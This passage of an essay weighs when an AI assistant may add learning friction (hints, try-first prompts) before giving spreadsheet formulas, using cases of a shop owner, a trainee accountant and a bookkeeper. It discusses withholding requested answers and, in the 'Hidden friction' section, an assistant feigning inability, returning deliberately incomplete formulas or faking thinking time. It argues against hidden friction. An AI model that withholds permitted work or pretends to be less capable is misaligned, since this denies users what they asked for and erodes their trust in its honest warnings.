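- **A difficulty that teaches.** If the effort isn't practice at the skill, or no correct answer follows, *b* is close to zero.
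- **Low cost.** The friction should take little time and shouldn't fall at a bad moment or on someone for whom extra typing is hard.
- **Openness.** The user should be able to tell that the assistant could simply answer, and why it hasn't yet.
- **An easy exit.** One short message should be enough, and the assistant should not argue with it.
- **No milder means.** If an explanation, a note or a question would do nearly as much good, the assistant should use that.

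Friction that users can't opt out of fails by definition, so it needs another justification, such as the user's advance consent, a parent's or teacher's authority, or danger to other people.

The shop owner has shown no sign of wanting to learn, so the assistant should write the formula. It can add a line about part-payments, which makes the accounts more likely to be right. Asking whether they want to learn would take them little effort, but there is little reason to ask unless something they write suggests an interest.

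The trainee accountant's case depends on what they have shared with the assistant. If they have sent only the request, the assistant can't distinguish them from the shop owner. If they have mentioned the exam, the assistant has evidence of an aim, and it can write the formula and offer a similar one to try later. If they upload a worksheet headed "practice exam", it could reasonably begin with a hint, or a worked example if the function is new to them, and add that a one-word reply will get them the full answer. This takes about as much effort as asking whether they want a hint. The only difference is what happens if the trainee simply carries on, and on a practice paper a hint is the better guess.

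The assistant may have a long record of the bookkeeper's requests, but habits aren't evidence of an aim. Although the bookkeeper would gain more than the trainee from a successful attempt, the assistant has a milder option than requiring one. After delivering the formula, it can mention once that it has written many like it and ask whether the bookkeeper would sometimes like to try first. If they say yes, the assistant can remember that, and the friction is no longer unrequested. If they say no, it should remember that too and not ask again.

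One objection to these conditions is that they favour people who talk about their goals. A bookkeeper who regrets losing the skill but never answers the question will keep losing it. Asking misses half of those who would benefit, which in the calculation is a loss of 3 points per user at *p* = 0.2. Imposing would recover those points, but the other users would lose 8.

### Hidden friction

An assistant could also make people practise without telling them. It could pretend it can't write formulas with conditions, return a formula with a piece missing, or show a "thinking" message for thirty seconds when it finished in two. People can't decline friction they don't notice, so hidden friction would probably keep more people practising than any open kind.

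Hiding the friction does not itself help people learn. They learn from producing an answer even when they know why they were asked to, as students do in class. By denying people the chance to refuse, hiding it only adds practice for those who would have declined and wastes the time of those who had good reason to.

A larger benefit doesn't justify hiding the friction, because the developer has no sound way to estimate that benefit without users correcting its guesses about what they want. A user who sees the friction can say that they already know the function, but a shop owner who believes the assistant can't write the formula has no reason to object and may end up adding payments by hand. The developer receives no complaint, so the design appears to be working.

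Pretending to be unable also makes it harder for users to know what an assistant can't do, and so when to check its work. If it sometimes claims to be unable for the user's own good, users have less reason to believe a sincere warning that it can't reliably work out an insulin dose. Askell and colleagues' instructions for Claude rule out handing over a watered-down result while pretending otherwise.

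Kant argued in 1795 that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. Thaler and Sunstein adopt a similar rule from John Rawls, that nobody should use a nudge they would be unwilling to defend in public. A company can announce a try-first default on its home page and the default will work at least as well as before, but if it announced that its assistant sometimes pretends to be unable to write formulas, users would stop believing the pretence.

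Users can consent to friction and still be surprised by it. A trainee who wants to get better at checking can ask the assistant to plant a mistake in one of every five formulas and reveal it afterwards. The trainee won't know which formula is wrong, so they have a reason to test them all.
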